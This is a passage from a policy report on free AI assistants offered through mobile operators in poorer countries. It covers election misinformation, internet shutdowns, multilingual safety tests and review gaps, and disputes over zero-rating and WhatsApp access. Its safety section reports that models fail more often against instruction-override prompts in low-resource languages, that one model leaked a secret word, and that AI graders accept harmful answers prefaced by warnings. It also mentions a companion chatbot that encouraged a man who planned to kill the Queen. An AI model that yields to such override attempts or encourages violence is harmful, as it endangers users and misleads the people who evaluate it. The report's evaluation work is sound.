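Both studies measured the effects of models instructed to persuade. A free assistant that gives a wrong death toll hasn't been instructed to persuade anyone, and its user may hardly notice the number. All the participants also lived in countries with plenty of other news. People with fewer sources might be easier to persuade because they have less to compare the claims with, or harder because they trust a local leader more than a phone. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment in a place with few sources of information.

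### From a wrong answer to political harm

An answer could do political harm in at least four ways. The ratings below are judgements of how strong the test evidence is that assistants give each kind of answer.

| Possible harm | Evidence that assistants could cause it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A voter follows a false rule | Strong for models from 2024 and 2025 | Tests of current models in African and South Asian languages |
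| Each side gets its own account of a killing | Strong for GPT-3.5, moderate for current models | A recent test of death tolls |
| An assistant confirms a rumour during unrest | Moderate | Tests during real unrest |
| A refusal leaves people with only rumours | Moderate for the refusals, weak for what follows | Studies of what users do next |

A Tamil speaker who is wrongly told to register to vote at a regional office could lose a day's pay or miss the deadline. This is the easiest harm to prevent, because officials know the right answer and can announce it on the radio. A few hundred such mistakes could decide a council seat, but there appears to be no documented case of this.

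Conflicting accounts of a killing would probably do harm more slowly. They could make each side more certain that the other is lying, and no single answer would stand out as the cause. Most people in a conflict already hear their own side's version from relatives, preachers and the radio, so the assistant may add little. It could do more damage among people who turn to it because they distrust all those sources and expect a machine to be neutral.

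An assistant that confirms a false rumour could cause harm within hours. People who have heard a rumour often ask about it as if it were true, for example by asking which road the attackers are coming down. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing details in questions about real news so that each question assumed something false. Models that scored between 88% and 96% on the normal questions scored between 19% and 70% on the changed ones, and the weakest model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. An assistant might be more careful with a question about an attack than with these ordinary news stories, but it would find no reliable coverage, in any language, of an attack that began an hour ago.

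No investigation appears to have traced a riot, an ethnic attack or election violence to an assistant's answer, but there are cases involving individuals. In one, a British court heard that a companion chatbot had encouraged a man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a character he considered his girlfriend, which is very different from asking an assistant such as Gemini for information about a curfew.

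The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that assistants are safe in a crisis. Far fewer people used them in 2023 than use them now, especially in poor countries, and few investigators would think to ask a suspect for old chats. In Myanmar, by contrast, investigators could search public Facebook posts.

### Governments that control the operator

A mobile operator needs a government licence and has masts, offices and staff in the country, so it can rarely refuse an order to block something. Nigeria made its operators block Twitter for seven months in 2021. Tanzania cut off the internet nationwide for several days, starting on election day in October 2025. Uganda's regulator ordered operators to suspend public internet access two days before the presidential election in January 2026.

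In January 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Zimbabwe's government ordered mobile operators to shut down the internet. Econet, the operator that has since promised its customers free Gemini, told customers it had to obey, and its founder, Strive Masiyiwa, said its managers would otherwise face prison. The High Court later ruled that the minister who gave the order had no authority to give it, but by then the worst of the crackdown was over.

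In a full internet shutdown, a data-free assistant stops working just when people most want to know whether the roads are safe. A telephone or text service like those in Zambia and Angola could continue, but the operator controls the short number people dial and can switch it off just as easily.

Internet shutdowns also affect what assistants can say later. Security forces in Tanzania killed protesters while the internet was off, and estimates of how many differ widely. When witnesses can't post and reporters can't file stories, there is less material for models to learn from or for searches to find, and the government's account makes up a larger share of the available information.

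Governments can be more selective than this. Encryption normally keeps an operator from changing individual answers in the Gemini or ChatGPT app, but the operator can block the whole app, slow it down or start charging for its data. Charging for data would be hard to notice from outside, since the app would still work for anyone who could pay.

An operator has more power over an assistant that runs through its own software, as Grameenphone's does in Bangladesh. Depending on how the service works, the operator could reject questions that contain a candidate's name, instruct the assistant to avoid the subject of protests, or hand over a list of users who asked about them. There appears to be no public record of a government ordering any of this, but such an order would probably be secret.

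A government could also leave the assistant running while blocking other sources of information. Uganda kept Facebook blocked for years after its 2021 election, even though it restored most of the internet. If news sites and social media are down and the free assistant still works, more people will ask it what is happening. It will have to answer from whatever people were still able to write and the government hasn't blocked.

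## Safety filters and human review outside the major languages

An assistant's safeguards tend to work best in English. The difference between languages is small in the strongest models of 2026 but much larger in the small open models that operators and charities can adapt cheaply. AI companies also publish almost nothing about which languages their reviewers read, so it is unclear who would notice a harmful answer in Hausa or Telugu.

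### A joint test in ten languages

The most detailed official test comes from AI safety institutes and other government-backed bodies in Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore led the work and announced it in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. The paper labels them only Model A and Model B, so readers cannot tell which is which.

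Of the 699 prompts in the full English set, 251 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, 148 concerned private information, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though for some languages they translated only part of the set. Human reviewers accepted an answer if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm.

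On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were judged acceptable. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Both models were weakest against attempts to trick them, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. Both models protected private information better in some other languages than in English. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points for the same kind of harm, so a mobile operator's choice of model could matter more than the language its customers speak.

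A third AI model also graded the answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay, the rate was 5% or less. Japanese has a lot of text online, so a shortage of text can't be the only cause of the disagreement. The AI grader tended to accept answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and these answers were the most common source of disagreement.

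The Telugu results show that a model can seem safe because its answers are useless. More than 75% of one model's answers to Telugu prompts were in English, and many answers counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. The answers almost never indicated that the model had not understood. In Kiswahili, the models sometimes repeated the question or mixed in English. One answer included a secret word while promising not to reveal it.

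The institutes ran most tests once, and a single native speaker reviewed all the Telugu answers. Some prompts came from a Japanese collection, so the Telugu test included questions about pupils at Japanese schools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies the exercise as "extractive collaboration" because the Singaporean team built the tools and ran the models, while the Kenyan team rated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the chapter about them. Kenyan staff did receive credit as co-authors, and the institutes discussed the kinds of harm together. But none of the five kinds specifically covered ethnic incitement or false election information, which could matter more in Kenya than copyright does.

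### Newer models

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. An AI model wrote scenarios set in countries where people speak these languages, each with two harmless and two harmful requests. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests and corrected the machine translations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored samples of several models' answers out of 100.

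| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Writing, English | Writing, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 47.1 | 53.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's safety score was almost the same in African languages as in English. The judge came from the same company and may have favoured Luna's style, but it would probably have done so in English too, so such a bias doesn't easily explain the small gap. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google offers in the Gemini app, scored about 5 points lower for safety and 24 lower for writing in African languages than in English.

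The small open models did much worse. Orange chose to adapt models from the Llama and gpt-oss families for its African customers. Extra training can help. Tiny Aya Earth, another small model, scored 75.5 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in African languages, and 86.8 after Azime and colleagues trained it on their examples.

As in the Telugu test, some answers to harmful requests were unhelpful only because they were garbled or incomplete. A test that counts these as refusals makes a model look safer than it is. Such a model could become more dangerous as its Hausa improves if its safety training doesn't improve too.

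*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also found a gap for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English. When the researchers translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe. The true rate could be higher, because a filter from the Llama Guard family judged the answers, and Azime and colleagues found that these filters tend to miss harmful requests in African languages.

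For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic tested harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. In Anthropic's own app, 99.53% of answers were harmless, compared with 94.67% through its developer API without the app's system prompt. Harmful answers were about 11 times as common through the API. A mobile operator or charity would build on the API, so it would need good instructions of its own to avoid this higher rate. Anthropic graded strictly and switched off some of its usual filters for the test, so neither figure is the rate users would see.

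### How a company could catch a bad answer

Suppose someone asks in Hausa how to treat a snakebite, and the assistant tells them to cut the wound, which makes the injury worse. The company has several chances to prevent or fix this mistake, but it could miss them all if nobody on its staff reads Hausa.

The safety gap between languages can start in training, when people write examples of good answers and choose the better of two attempts by the model. A company without Hausa readers to do this work has to hope that training in English carries over. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in English in several models. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, harmful requests mostly produced less than 10% of that signal, though this doesn't mean that the models obey 90% of harmful requests. The researchers think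 that the models represent the harmful idea but don't connect it to refusing. GPT-5.6 Luna's results show that a company can largely close the gap.

Machine translation of the training examples can introduce other mistakes. In the joint test, an English prompt about forging handwriting became a Malay prompt about copying it. A model trained to refuse the Malay version would learn to reject a harmless request.

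Automatic filters check questions and answers while the assistant is in use. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a layered system in which small, fast filters select what a slower, more thorough model examines. If the fast filter misinterprets a message in Hausa, the slower model may never receive it. Even a filter that handles Hausa well may let the snakebite answer through, as Viamo's filter might in Zambia.

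Nearly half of the specialised filters Azime and colleagues tested scored 53.1 or less out of 100 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in African languages, where guessing would score about 50. Large commercial models did much better but cost more to run on every message. A small filter trained for the purpose may be a cheaper option, and the one Azime and colleagues built performed competitively with models up to 30 times its size.

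If the filters miss a harmful answer, a user who notices can report it. On social media, other people can also report a harmful post. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, found that people who write in Maghrebi Arabic, the dialects of north-west Africa, organise mass reports because the ordinary reporting tools don't work well (Thakur, *New CDT research report*). Users of an assistant can't report an answer together, because its answers are private.

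Someone who can read the report then has to review it, and the company has to correct the problem. It can retrain the model or change its instructions, but it has to test the result in Hausa, with several wordings, to know whether the fix worked. Automated tests can be wrong here too. In the joint test, the AI grader did not count a Kiswahili answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. An existing program for detecting refusals scored below 70 out of 100 on the AfriGuard data, while one that Azime and colleagues trained on African languages scored above 90.

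### Who reads the reports

*Content Moderation in the Global South* compares how social media companies moderate posts in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, an indigenous language family of the Andes. It is based on 18 months of research by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). The research doesn't cover AI assistants, but reviewing their responses takes the same knowledge of a language and its politics as reviewing posts.

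Part of the problem is how companies spend their money. Shahid (2024) points out in *Colonialism in Content Moderation Research* that about three quarters of internet users are in non-English-speaking countries of the Global South, but social media companies devote most of their moderation resources to English speakers in the West. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in CDT's four languages. They blame low investment in less profitable markets as well as the shortage of text. If they are right, collecting more Hausa text won't be enough without also paying for Hausa reviewers.

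A reviewer may also know the language but not the dialect. About 100 million people speak Maghrebi Arabic, which differs so much from the Arabic of Iraq or the Gulf that a reviewer from Baghdad could misread a Moroccan joke as a threat. A company with Arabic reviewers may therefore still be unable to review Moroccan conversations. CDT found that automated moderation suffers from poor training data in Maghrebi dialects and from a lack of diversity in the teams that build language software. Some users avoid wording they think the software will catch because they fear political censorship. Similarly, a Tamil-speaking reviewer in India may miss a reference that a Sri Lankan would understand.

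One reviewer per language is also too few. Four Korean reviewers in the joint test often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. With a single reviewer, as in Telugu, nobody would notice such mistakes.

Labelling and reviewing harmful content can be badly paid and distressing. TIME reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a safety filter. Former Facebook moderators in Nairobi have gone to court over their treatment and psychological harm. People in such jobs have good reason to leave, and a company with three Amharic reviewers loses a third of its Amharic review capacity when one does.

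Companies increasingly use AI for this work too. Thakur (2025) notes in *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* that many social media platforms now use language models to help with moderation. This could work well in Swahili, where the best models are strong. In a language that models handle poorly, the reviewing model is likely to miss the assistant's mistakes.

### When the assistant refuses a harmless question

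A company that can't tell which answers in a language are harmful may block more answers. This protects its reputation, but users lose useful ones. Many of the filters that Azime and colleagues tested flagged harmless requests in African languages.

Harmful questions are rare, so most of the questions blocked by even a fairly accurate filter can be harmless. Suppose that 1 question in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of the harmful questions but also blocks 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 questions, it would block 90 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, or about 55 harmless questions for each harmful one.

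Many of the blocked questions would probably concern subjects that sound dangerous, such as how much pesticide to mix, how to avoid pregnancy, or whether an armed group has closed a road. Viamo's filter had this problem with questions about domestic violence. If the free assistant refuses to answer, someone with no other source may have to guess how much pesticide to use, and counts of harmful answers won't include the refusal.

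Anthropic's results suggest that a good model can keep this problem small, at least in languages it handles well. The standing instructions in its app cut harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47% and raised refusals of harmless but sensitive questions from zero to 0.34%. That is a good trade, but Anthropic tested the instructions only in the same seven languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa.

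Some refusals are still better than an answer. The reviewer of the Telugu results thought that models with such poor Telugu should usually have replied that they didn't understand. For a person with a snakebite, that reply would be better than confident instructions to cut the wound, because they would at least know to ask somebody else.

### What companies disclose

Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms to compare answers, test safety and try to make its models misbehave. It requires the platforms to pay fairly and look after workers' wellbeing, but its report on Fable 5.1 doesn't give the number of workers, their pay or their languages. The report also combines the safety results for seven languages into an average of 94.67%. If Anthropic tested the same number of requests in each language, one of them could have scored as low as 63%.

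Google reveals less about languages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) includes an automated test called "Multilingual Safety" but doesn't name the languages or give a score. It reports only that the violation rate was 5.45 percentage points lower than the previous model's, which must therefore have been at least 5.45%. Google's staff checked the flagged answers and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Specialist teams also test the model by hand, but Google doesn't give their size or languages. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says that both people and automated systems monitor its products after launch.

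OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard filter in 14 languages using a translated knowledge exam. A filter could answer biology questions correctly in a language and still fail to recognise a threat written in that language.

None of these three companies appears to publish how many people review conversations in each language. Facebook did eventually give a figure for Burmese, and the European Union requires the largest online platforms to report how many human moderators they have for each of its official languages. These include Maltese, which about half a million people speak, but not Hausa. The three companies might still argue that publishing a low number would show attackers where supervision is weakest.

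## Rules on free data: India, South Africa and the WhatsApp dispute

Telecoms regulators have little say over how an AI company reviews its assistant's answers, but they can decide whether an operator may give away the mobile data the assistant uses. India bans data prices that depend on which app or site a customer opens. South Africa requires operators to make some charities' websites free to visit. In January 2026, Meta barred rival assistants from WhatsApp, which is many people's easiest route to an assistant. Competition authorities in Europe, Brazil and Africa are challenging that decision.

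### India's ban on prices that depend on content

On 8 February 2016, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) issued the *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016*, which ended Facebook's Free Basics in India. The regulations bar operators from charging customers different prices for data depending on its content. A megabyte has to cost the same on one social network as on another, or on a shopping site.

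Operators also can't sign any contract that has the same effect, so the ban applies even if the app's owner pays for the free data. Refunds count as part of the price. Otherwise an operator could charge everyone the normal rate and then refund people who used a favoured app.

TRAI can order an operator to withdraw an offer and fine it 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million rupees (about $74,000 at the time). For a company with hundreds of millions of customers, having to withdraw the offer is the more serious penalty.

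The ban has few exceptions. An operator may cut the price of reaching emergency services, or of data during a grave public emergency, if it reports the cut to TRAI within seven working days. The ban doesn't cover closed networks, where data never travels over the internet, unless an operator uses one to evade the rule. An operator can also vary prices for reasons unrelated to content, so it may give away a limited amount of data that works for the whole internet.

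Most Indians were still offline in 2016, which was central to TRAI's reasoning. It feared that if operators chose which content was free, these people's outlook would be "shaped only by the information made available" in those offers. It doubted that they would later move on to the full internet, because those who couldn't afford data before still wouldn't be able to. TRAI also expected large companies to get better deals than small ones, and operators to favour their own services. Clearer terms would not solve this, because someone who has never used the internet can't judge what an offer leaves out.

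Operators replied that free apps bring in new customers, that other industries charge different prices for similar things, and that there was no evidence of harm. The United States and the European Union examined each offer separately at the time, but TRAI decided that this would be slow, leave companies unsure what was legal, and favour those that could afford lawyers. The Netherlands and Chile had already banned such offers. The EU has since moved closer to India's position. In 2021 its highest court ruled that zero-rating options from Vodafone and Telekom Deutschland in Germany broke EU law on open internet access.

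### A free assistant and a free subscription in India

An Indian operator that copied Vodafone Türkiye's offer of free data for ChatGPT would almost certainly break the rule, because customers would pay nothing for data used on ChatGPT but the normal price for data used on Gemini or a newspaper's website.

Jio's free Google AI Pro plan probably does not break TRAI's rule, which covers only the price of data. Jio's customers pay the same for data whichever assistant they open, and save only on the software. In its explanatory notes, TRAI objects slightly more broadly to arrangements that "in effect make accessing some content cheaper". A strict regulator could try to apply those words to a subscription, despite the narrower wording of the ban itself.

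The rule therefore allows the offer that helps people who already buy data, and forbids the one that could reach people with an empty balance. TRAI's reasoning partly justifies this, because someone whose only free app is the assistant can't follow a link to check an answer, as a subscriber with data can. But the two offers do similar damage to competition. A small Indian company that wants to sell an assistant in Tamil has to compete with one that Jio's customers get free.

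The rule doesn't cover phone lines and text services, such as those in Zambia and Angola, because the customer doesn't use internet data. An operator could also run an assistant on computers inside its own network and call this a closed network, though TRAI might treat it as evasion.

TRAI's preferred alternative, free data that customers can use on any site or app, would suit an assistant quite well. Twenty typed questions a day use about 30 megabytes a month, by the generous estimate given earlier. If an operator gave every customer 100 megabytes a month, someone who asked that many questions could also open about 28 average web pages. At Sierra Leone's price, 100 megabytes costs about 10 cents. But a customer could use it all on a few minutes of video, and an AI company has less reason to help pay for data that people can use on its competitors' services.

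### South Africa's licence condition

South Africa's communications regulator, ICASA, auctioned radio frequencies to mobile operators in 2022 on the condition that they zero-rate the digital content of public benefit organisations, which are mostly charities with an approved tax status. *Deadline looms for mobile network operators to implement their zero-rating obligations* (Baldock, 2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for operators including MTN, Vodacom and Cell C.

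Baldock's article is a press release that presents the case of the DG Murray Trust, a South African foundation. According to the trust, operators allowed for the income they would lose by providing free data when they decided how much to bid. If so, the public has already paid for that data through lower auction prices.

The trust complained that by August 2026 the major operators had zero-rated only fifteen of the thousands of organisations that might be eligible. Rain, a smaller operator, had zero-rated at least two dozen. The trust also said it had heard nothing meaningful from most operators, or from ICASA, about how the condition would work in practice.

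The trust is an interested party. It has worked on cheaper access to this kind of content since 2013, and it runs the Social Innovation Register, through which it checks whether organisations qualify so that each operator doesn't have to. More zero-rating would make the register more important. The operators may have had a reason to wait, because even the trust says ICASA had not explained how it would enforce the condition.

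During the Covid-19 pandemic, the South African government required mobile operators to zero-rate educational sites and health information about the virus. Where operators chose the sites themselves, a site could be free on one network but not on another, or free only up to a limit. A charity's zero-rated page may also load videos or fonts from other companies' servers, and customers pay for that data unless the operator adds those addresses to its free list.

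The condition does not require anyone to zero-rate Gemini or ChatGPT, because they are commercial products. It could still make a free assistant safer to use. If an assistant gives a new mother advice on breastfeeding and links to a zero-rated health charity, she can check the advice without paying. A charity's own chatbot might also qualify if it runs on the charity's website. If it runs inside WhatsApp, the operator can't easily make it free without making other WhatsApp messages free too, because they all travel through the same servers.

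### What Meta allows on WhatsApp

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of its WhatsApp Business Platform, which organisations use to connect their own software to WhatsApp. A new clause, which Deccan Herald printed, bars AI providers from using the platform when AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" they offer. Meta decides "in its sole discretion" whether AI is a service's primary functionality. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026. It did not affect Meta AI, the company's own assistant, which is built into WhatsApp and doesn't use the platform.

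A shop can therefore still use an AI to answer questions about its opening hours, but in most countries OpenAI can't offer ChatGPT as a contact that people can message about anything. Meta says it designed the platform for companies to talk to their customers, not to distribute assistants, according to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*. Mwanaspoti's *Comesa’s Meta probe raises local AI bots control stakes* reports that Meta also says the change is necessary to protect WhatsApp's integrity.

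This matters for free data because operators often discount WhatsApp. Someone with a cheap WhatsApp bundle can probably use Meta AI at no extra cost, but needs ordinary data for the ChatGPT app. An operator can therefore make one company's assistant the cheapest in the country without signing any agreement about AI.

Under pressure from the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, Meta offered in March 2026 to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The fee was roughly 6 to 15 US cents per message, depending on the country, according to Sarram (2025) in *WhatsApp AI policy in 2026*. That would have been 200 to 500 times the computing cost of the Sierra Leonean teachers' chatbot, which was about 0.03 cents per answer at 2024 prices. Leading models cost more to run, but a free assistant's provider could hardly afford such a fee. Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust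 Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta offered a month of free access instead in May.

### The competition cases

The Commission did not accept either offer. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee as equivalent in practice to the earlier ban. The order does not settle whether Meta broke the law. It lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest, according to Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). The Commission has used this power only twice under current EU competition law.

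Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that Meta called the decision "regulatory overreach" and said that European companies that pay for the platform would be subsidising OpenAI and other giants. Meta's subsidy argument has become stronger since October, when it began charging other organisations for their replies. A German clinic now pays to answer a patient on WhatsApp, while OpenAI can answer the same person for free. But the clinic doesn't compete with Meta AI, and the Commission is concerned that Meta could use its hold on messaging to win the market for assistants.

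| Authority | What it did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Opened a case in December 2025; ordered free access in June 2026 | Rivals have free access; appeal and main case continue |
| Italy's competition authority | Opened a case in July 2025; later imposed temporary measures | Rivals have had free access since 13 May |
| Brazil's competition authority, CADE | Ordered Meta to suspend the ban in January 2026; ruled in April that it could not charge | Meta still listed charges in mid-October |
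| COMESA's competition commission | Announced an investigation in February 2026 | No African country on Meta's list of exceptions in mid-October |

Meta filed its appeal at the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission has since published its full decision. The decision rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

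Italy's case began before the ban. The authority first investigated Meta's decision to build Meta AI into WhatsApp, and widened the case after Meta changed its terms, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*.

In Brazil, CADE's tribunal upheld the order to suspend the ban on 4 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction*. Meta then let rivals in but charged them for each message, arguing that the order did not forbid a reasonable fee. CADE disagreed in April and upheld an existing fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta complied. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated on 15 October, still shows charges for Brazil. If the fine ran without a break from 23 April until that update, it would total about 44 million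 reais for that period. It is unclear whether Meta has paid any of it.

According to that page, Meta allows general-purpose assistants only where it is legally required to. Besides Brazil, the page lists the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Türkiye, where rivals gained free access on 15 October.

The African case could affect Kenya, Zambia and Zimbabwe, which belong to the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA). South Africa, Nigeria and Sierra Leone are not members. COMESA's competition commission acted on a complaint from AdLegal, a Ugandan consumer group whose director, Aziz Kitaka, wants Africans to have the same protection as Europeans. According to Natoolo's *COMESA Watchdog Intensifies Probe Into Meta*, the commission says it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the new terms substantially lessened competition. As of June, the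 commission had not set an end date.

### What changes for school and health chatbots

The ban probably doesn't cover most chatbots that schools, clinics and charities run, but its wording leaves room for doubt. A clinic that uses AI to book appointments is clearly offering something besides AI. Meta could classify a service like the Sierra Leonean chatbot either way. That chatbot answered only questions about education, so it was not a general-purpose assistant, but AI answers were the whole product. A WhatsApp version of Viamo's assistant, which takes questions on almost any subject, would be much more likely to fall under the ban.

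WhatsApp says its rules also bar organisations from using it to send health information if local law requires a more secure system.

The new charges affect nearly all of these chatbots. From 1 October, organisations pay for each reply they send, whether a person or another company's AI wrote it (Meta, 2026). Replies had been free since November 2024. The first 1,000 each month are still free, according to Gupshup's *October 2026* (2026), and rates differ by country.

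In July, Brazil's rate for the type of message on which the new price is based was 0.68 US cents. If the Sierra Leonean chatbot's operators had to pay that rate, a thousand answers beyond the free allowance would cost $6.80 to deliver and about $7.10 in total at 2024 computing prices, compared with $2.41 to load a thousand web pages. Any delivery rate above about a fifth of a cent would reverse the finding that AI was 87% cheaper than the web. Teachers would still save money, because the operators would pay the delivery charge.

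A small service could afford this, since delivering all 40,350 answers in that study would have cost at most $274 over 17 months. Larger services face bigger bills, and ICTworks collected informal estimates from the organisations that run them. A South African chatbot on sexuality and mental health, with 10,000 users a month, expected to pay $4,560 more each month, or 46 cents per user. A South African learning service with 3 million interactions a month expected to pay $3,616 more. An organisation in India was unconcerned because its cost per participant would remain close to nothing.

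Charging by the message also encourages short conversations. Turn.io, whose software many of these chatbots use, advised its customers to cut down on back-and-forth. That may suit somebody who wants a clinic's address, but it is worse for a farmer whose first question was too vague, or a woman who needs several messages before she can say that her husband hits her. A charity can't avoid the charge by referring difficult cases to human counsellors, because their replies cost the same as replies from software.

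Meta does not charge for delivering messages for 72 hours when a user starts the conversation by clicking on an advertisement bought from Meta. A charity can therefore reduce its message bill by buying advertising from Meta. Some organisations want Meta to exempt non-profits from delivery charges instead.

### Whether free apps bring people online

*Beyond 'zero sum'* (Hoskins, 2019) reports a claim from Facebook's own research that half of Free Basics users went on to pay for full internet access. In a survey by the Alliance for Affordable Internet, only 12% of people who had used zero-rated services were new to the internet. These figures could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Of every 100 such users, 50 might later pay for data, but at most 12 of those 50 could be newcomers. The other 38 or more had been online before and might well have bought data anyway. A study for the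 Mozilla Foundation in seven developing countries also found little support for the idea that free apps lead people to the wider internet.

The surveys suggest that many people use free apps to save money, sending messages on the free app and keeping their paid data for everything else. This helps people on low incomes, even though it doesn't bring anyone new online. It also makes a free assistant less worrying, because people who manage their data this way can use their paid data to check an important answer.

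Neither survey covered assistants, which may attract different people than Free Basics did. Free Basics offered reduced versions of sites that people with data could already open in full, while an assistant can answer questions people would never have searched for.

### Prices and weaker rivals

Zero-rating attracts customers only when data is limited or expensive, so an operator that makes money from free-app bundles may have less reason to cut the price of ordinary data. India's experience suggests that a country can have cheap data without zero-rating. Prices there fell steeply after Jio entered the market in September 2016, seven months after TRAI's ban. Competition from Jio was probably the main cause, but the ban did not prevent the fall.

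Supporters of zero-rating argue that app companies could pay operators for free data and that the money could help build rural masts. Hoskins points out that outsiders cannot verify this because the agreements are secret. The same is true of the Cassava deal.

The evidence is stronger that zero-rating favours companies that are already large. Hoskins cites a survey of 100 countries, and operators zero-rated at least one Facebook-owned app in each of them. Operators want to advertise services customers already know, and a new company lacks both the fame and the money to get its service zero-rated. If a university in Kampala built an assistant for Luganda speakers, it would have the same difficulty competing with Gemini.

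Free data can instead increase competition among operators, since a small operator that gives away a popular app may win customers from a dominant one. If operators compete hard, a customer who dislikes one network's free assistant can change SIM cards. Switching helps less if Cassava, or a similar intermediary, supplies the same assistant to every operator.

### Judging each offer in context

Hoskins thinks that banning free data completely and allowing it without restriction are both mistakes, and recommends looking at who controls the market, what data costs and how many people are offline. In the four countries in the study, the share of prepaid services that included free or discounted apps in July 2017 ranged from 33% in South Africa to 72% in Mexico, 76% in Brazil and 100% in Colombia.

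Hoskins considers discrimination more serious when the customer gets no data for the rest of the internet, or when the free app keeps working after the paid data has run out. A zero-rated assistant almost by definition keeps working after the data runs out, and a customer who never buys data has no access to the rest of the internet either. Free access to non-commercial content on any network is the least serious form, and Hoskins thinks only absolutists should object to it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which owns Wikipedia, arranged such access with operators in poorer countries until 2018, and South Africa's condition follows the same principle.

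By these standards, Beeline's free data for three competing assistants in Kyrgyzstan is better than free data for only one. It would be better if the free data also covered the pages that the assistants cite.

This approach is persuasive in principle, since the same offer can be harmless in Germany and risky in Chad. Its weakness, which TRAI identified in 2016, is that examining each case takes time. The European Commission, which has far more staff than most African regulators, issued its temporary order almost five months after Meta's ban took effect. COMESA's investigation had been open for eight months by mid-October, and Meta still listed no exception for any COMESA member. An investigation that long would have outlasted Econet's free Gemini offer, which ran for six months.

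A regulator could avoid much of the delay by publishing conditions in advance. For example, it could allow a free assistant only if the operator offered the same terms to any competing assistant and gave every user some data for the rest of the internet. ICASA's experience suggests that enforcing a condition is harder than writing one. It attached a condition to its auction in 2022, and in August 2026 the DG Murray Trust was still waiting to hear how it would be enforced.

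## What the companies owe these users

Companies have responsibilities to the users of a free assistant from its launch, which can come long before a regulator examines it. The main standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, governments should protect people from abuse by companies, companies should respect people's rights, and people who suffer harm should be able to get a remedy. For an assistant, the relevant rights include the rights to life, health, privacy, access to information and the vote.

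Businesses of every size are expected to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. A small firm can use simpler procedures than Google, unless it might cause severe harm. Shift's *Pillar 2*, which reprints the section on companies with its official commentary, explains that a company's failure to act can count as much as its actions.

Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017) describes the principles as an authoritative but voluntary framework that does not define legal liability. The principles still have some force because companies including Google and Meta have publicly committed to them.

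### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

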